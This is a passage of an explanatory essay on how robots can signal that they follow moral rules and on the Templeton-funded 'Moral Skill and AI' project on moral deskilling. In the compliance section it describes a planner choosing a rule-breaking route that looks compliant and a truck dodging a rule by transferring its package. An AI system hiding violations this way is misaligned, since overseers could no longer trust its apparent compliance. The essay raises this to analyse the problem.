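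The 2026 paper does not build on Benn's work or cite either 2021 paper. Rani and colleagues write that earlier research had used similar ideas to communicate a robot's goals, but not what it is trying to avoid. They overlook the 2021 papers, which dealt with a closely related problem. The two groups seem to have reached similar ideas separately, both drawing on earlier research into how robots can make their intentions clear.

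That research has since begun to address partial views as well. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) deals with robots that observers can see for only part of a journey, and with cases where some observers are hostile. A truck carrying valuable drugs might need to prove to an inspector that it avoided C without revealing its location to thieves. Delivering the messages after the truck returns, as in the 2021 example, would help.

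### Paying for the detour

With the invented costs, signalling adds 2.2, or 22 per cent, to the minimum cost of a permissible plan. Grastien and colleagues say that agents should perform *only* unambiguously permissible courses of action, so an agent could never decide that the detour isn't worth taking. This is hard to accept in an emergency. A robot carrying blood to an operating theatre should not take a longer route to reassure someone who will read its messages the next day.

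*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reports a more flexible view from earlier research, that robots can always make their goals clearer at some cost and that designers nearly always have to balance the two. For the truck, the balance depends on how people respond when its behaviour is ambiguous. If an unnecessary intervention costs 20, the detour is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of one by more than 11 percentage points. Lost trust is harder to quantify. It may also be unfair to make the customer wait longer because the observer is suspicious.

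Giving the observer better information may be more efficient than changing the robot's route. If the messages recorded direction as well as location, one message from B1 would be enough. The truck could take its lowest-cost permissible route, at 10.1, and any rule-breaking route that produced the same message would cost at least 4 more. In a home or a hospital, though, better information may mean more cameras. Benn and Lazar's objection to constant recording applies there, and it may be better for the robot to take a longer route to the linen cupboard.

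### Compliance and good values

A successful signal is evidence that the robot followed the rule on this occasion. Commitment also includes what the robot would do if breaking the rule were cheap and nobody could find out, and the δ test provides little evidence of that. The observer infers from the expense of a violation that the truck complied, and that inference is just as good if the truck's software is designed only to save money. Repeatedly paying for the detour is better evidence of commitment, but an operator who only wants to avoid inspections would pay for it too.

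A robot can also follow a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls this norm avoidance, and gives the example of an agent that deliberately triggers an exception to a norm to achieve its goal. The truck could transfer the package to a second vehicle at the edge of C and collect it on the other side. If the rule covers only the first truck, this plan is permissible, and the truck could signal its compliance perfectly.

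People working well with a robot is also weak evidence that it follows moral rules. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studied people and robots passing in a hallway. One robot signalled early which side it would take but picked the side at random. It coordinated better with people than robots that gave no such signal, although it followed the usual convention less often. The robots without a signal ended up on the conventional side in 76 and 81 per cent of encounters and received the lowest ratings. Keeping to one side of a hallway is hardly a moral rule, but the result shows that people can benefit from a robot's clarity whether or not it follows their norms.

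Planning software can also use the same calculations to hide a violation. In the second round of the truck example, it finds a route that takes the package through C but looks exactly like a permissible one. This is the best argument for requiring acceptable plans nearly all the time. If compliant trucks always take the long road, a single message from B1 is a good reason to inspect the truck, but if they take it only when convenient, a truck that has broken the rule can look compliant.

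## Whether automation weakens human moral skill

As machines get better at following moral rules, and at showing that they do, it becomes more tempting to leave moral decisions to them. Lazar directed and Benn co-directed Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence, a project to study how this would affect people's own judgment. Their term for handing morally significant decisions to machines is "moral automation". "Moral deskilling" is the loss of skill in moral judgment that could follow, either because people no longer practise or because they defer to the machine.

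The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave the project US$233,680. The other investigators were the philosopher Colin Klein, the sociologist Jenny Davis and Toni Erskine, who studies international politics. The foundation's page, *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the grant's dates as July 2021 to June 2024, and this is the best guide to when it ran. Benn's CV gives 2020 to 2023, but it lists little from after 2019, so those dates were probably the plan at the time. Lazar's CV lists the grant under 2019, which may be when the team applied for the money or won it.

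Benn and Lazar discussed the subject with Rashna Farrukh on *The Philosopher's Zone*, an ABC Radio National programme. Lazar's CV, on the MINT website, lists the interview as "AI and moral intuition: use it or lose it?" and dates it to 2019. According to the notice from Humanising Machine Intelligence, they discussed whether automating moral work threatens people's capacity for moral judgment, much as automation has damaged other skills. The notice does not include either speaker's answer.

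### Two routes to deskilling

The idea of moral deskilling comes from Shannon Vallor, the speaker at HMI's launch. In a 2015 paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor argued that technology can disrupt moral skills as easily as it disrupts machining or shoemaking. Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* also credits Vallor and defines the term as a loss of skill through lack of experience and practice. The proposal for HMI's Templeton project, *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, includes this argument about practice and adds a second one about deference.

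According to the argument from practice, moral judgment is a kind of practical wisdom that people develop only through experience. If machines make the decisions, people get less of that experience and do not acquire the skill. One objection is that people might learn moral judgment by reading and arguing, even if behaving well takes practice. The team expected to reply that good judgment requires sensitivity to what matters morally in a situation, which people are unlikely to have without much relevant experience. If that is right, almost everyone should accept the argument, not only virtue ethicists, who put good character at the centre of morality.

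The reply shows that people need experience, but not that they need to make the decisions themselves. A nurse who has spent years with frightened patients may see what matters to them even if doctors always choose the treatment. Most people also never sentence an offender or assess a benefits claim, so automating those decisions would take practice away from judges and caseworkers rather than from the public. The argument applies more widely only if moral automation reaches everyday life. The team thought it would, with personal AI choosing between people's conflicting commitments, helping to raise their children and advising them on what to say to each other.

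The argument from deference starts from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who reported that people tend to defer to automated systems. AI systems also often give reliable verdicts without showing their reasoning. People who defer to such systems will gradually lose the connection between a verdict and the reasons for it. The team's example is a high court that replaces its written judgments with an AI that simply rules for one side or the other. Lawyers would then spend their time predicting the AI's rulings, and their skill in legal reasoning would decline.

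That example is out of date, because language models can now write pages of reasons for any verdict. But people can defer to a verdict with reasons as easily as to one without, and the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its answer.

### Why it would matter

Someone might accept that moral skill will decline but not consider it a great loss. In the Substack post *No, AI won't deskill students*, carlolc points out that people usually worry about losing a capacity they still need, and that they may or may not still need it once a machine does the task. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division.

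The team had two practical reasons for thinking that moral judgment is different. One comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that the more efficient an automated system is, the less practice its operators get and the more skill they need when it fails. People learn to deal with hard moral cases by dealing with easy ones first. If a machine settles all the easy ones, people will face the hard ones without that training. The team expected failures mainly in unfamiliar cases, because the AI of the time was easy to fool and performed badly on anything unlike its training data. Current systems perform much better, so failures are rarer, but by Bainbridge's reasoning this also leaves people less prepared for them.

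The other practical reason applies even if the machine never fails. Moral norms change, but systems that learn from past data tend to reproduce past values, so someone has to notice when those values are wrong and correct the system. For example, a benefits system trained on decisions from 1960 might treat every married woman as her husband's dependant.

The team also planned to explore whether moral skill matters for its own sake. One suggestion, which they took from Vallor and traced to Aristotle, is that having morally skilled people in the world is good in itself. Another, from Kant, is that part of respecting people may be thinking carefully before doing something that seriously affects their lives. The Kantian point is an objection to automation rather than to deskilling, because an official who leaves a claim to a machine may fail to show the claimant respect even if the official's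 own judgment hasn't declined.

### Remedies and hopes

The team did not want to stop moral automation altogether. They thought the benefits might justify deskilling in some areas, while in others the risk might be so great that people should not automate. They also looked for ways to automate decisions without weakening people's moral skill.

One proposal was to have the machine refer a random sample of each kind of case to people for a decision. The alternatives have problems, since people who only watch a reliable machine become complacent, and having them approve every decision saves no time. If a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month, for example, its staff might decide a random 500. Most of these will be routine, and routine cases train people for hard ones. Staff would miss this training if they received only the claims that were difficult for the machine. But if the machine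 is more accurate than the staff, 500 claimants a month risk a worse decision so that officials can practise. Sampling also does not answer the Kantian objection, since nobody thinks about the other 9,500 claims.

The team also proposed variety as a remedy. A society can keep its moral competence if it leaves enough decisions to people, even if it doesn't leave them all. The team also wanted several competing AI systems, so that people would still use their judgment in designing and choosing between them, and suggested making it easier for new companies to enter the market. Benn and Lazar are more wary of competition in their paper on automated influence, fearing that smaller companies would race to the bottom.

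To discourage people from deferring to machines, the team proposed machines that give reasons for their verdicts. This helps only if people examine the reasons, so it might work best if people had to reach their own view first.

The proposal also has a hopeful side, which the team called upskilling. They expected AI to help in three ways:

- **Time for other people.** If robots order the groceries and cook the meals, parents can be more involved with their children.
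- **Moral knowledge.** Writing and printing led to progress in moral thought, and AI might too. Teaching morality to a machine could shed light on morality itself, and AI could help philosophers separate reliable intuitions from self-serving ones.
- **New ways to do good.** Helping the world's most vulnerable people once meant moving to where they lived, but now people can help from a distance. Philosophers often say that "ought implies can". The team's point was that being able to help can also create a duty to do so.

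Only the second is clearly about moral skill. A parent with a free evening could become more attentive but may not, and cooking for a child is one way to learn what the child needs. Gaining new ways to help people also does not make anyone better at judging how to use them.

### What the project produced

The team planned an experiment to test whether automating moral decisions makes people more likely to cheat. Participants would first do an activity in which they made the moral decisions themselves, shared them with a machine or left them entirely to the machine. They would then have a chance to cheat on a task.

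The experiment probably never took place, since the foundation lists no results and neither Lazar's CV nor that of Schuster, the project's postdoctoral researcher, mentions it. It would have been a weak test anyway. People often cheat knowing that it is wrong, so cheating is better evidence of their motives than of their judgment. One laboratory session is also too short for a skill to fade.

The main publication is a philosophical paper that acknowledges Templeton funding and reports no new data. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue that paying attention well is a moral skill. Doing it well depends on what people attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. A babysitter who stares at a phone all evening is negligent even if nothing goes wrong. People improve through practice and feedback, such as being told as children not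 to stare at someone in a wheelchair.

Recommender systems take over some of this work, and companies design them to keep users engaged rather than to show them what matters. Schuster and Lazar think relying on these systems would be a problem even if the recommendations were always good. Someone who thinks about a depressed friend only when the friend's posts appear in a newsfeed is not responding to their own moral reasons, and will forget the friend if the posts stop appearing.

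This example supports the argument from practice better than courts or welfare offices do, because billions of people use these systems for hours a day. But the evidence is still thin, and Schuster and Lazar admit that it is "indirect and correlative". They cite research showing that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, and that drivers of partly automated cars stop monitoring them properly. They also complain that the big platforms do not give independent researchers the access needed to establish cause and effect.

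As a remedy, Schuster and Lazar suggest a language model that asks users about their values, picks content to match and explains its choices. They hope the conversation would keep users actively involved, but acknowledge that people may not want to spend the time. A user who simply trusted the model would get no more practice than before.

Schuster published another paper on the subject, *The Skill Model: A Dilemma for Virtue Ethics*, in 2023. Schuster had presented it at a conference in 2020, before joining ANU, so the project did not prompt it. Schuster also wrote *Role-Taking Skill and Online Marginalization* with Jenny Davis. MINT records talks on it in 2023 and 2024, but Schuster's CV does not list it among the published articles. A student, Ben Robinson, won a scholarship to work on moral skill.

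Benn is not an author of any of these papers. Benn's move to Cambridge, probably partway through the grant, may explain why. The project also became narrower. The proposal included philosophy, social psychology and computer science, but a later summary, MINT's *Templeton World Charity Foundation*, mentions only the first two.

### What recent studies measure

There is now good reason to think AI can weaken some professional skills. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that flags polyps during colonoscopies. The doctors then found precancerous growths in about 22 per cent of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28 per cent before its introduction. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of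 the fall.

Spotting polyps is not itself a moral skill, but it depends on noticing things, which is the part of moral skill that Schuster and Lazar write about. Laboratory results help show doctors when their standards are slipping, but people whose moral attention declined might get no such warning.

The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. In a newspaper column, *AI risks making us all stupid*, Hertz (2025) called for action in response to a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The study surveyed 319 people who used AI at work, and those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. But these were people's own accounts of particular tasks, and people can make less effort to think critically without losing the ability to do so. Another 2025 survey found that younger people relied more on AI and scored lower on critical thinking, but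 it cannot establish whether either caused the other. Neither survey measured moral judgment.

Köbis and colleagues studied moral behaviour in a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they instead had a machine report the numbers and gave it a general goal, anywhere from accuracy to profit, only 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty.

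These results concern how people behave while a machine is acting for them. The team's cheating experiment would have tested what people do afterwards, on their own. Köbis's participants still knew that lying is wrong, and they might have been as honest as before if they had gone back to reporting the numbers themselves. The blogger nityaak5 suggests that people delegate such tasks to avoid the discomfort of deciding. People who did this for years would go without the practice that the Templeton team thought they needed. The experiments were too short to show whether that would harm their judgment.

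A proper test would follow people over time. Researchers could ask caseworkers to judge a set of difficult claims before their office introduced AI, and a similar set without its help a year later, and compare them with caseworkers in an office that had not introduced it. The answers would be hard to score because people disagree about the right verdict. *Discerning What Matters* (2026), which Lazar wrote with Daniel Kilov and others, could help. It assesses the moral competence of language models by their perception, reasoning, self-knowledge, action and reflection, and draws on philosophical research on moral skill. Researchers could adapt its method to people by scoring caseworkers on what they notice and the reasons they give.
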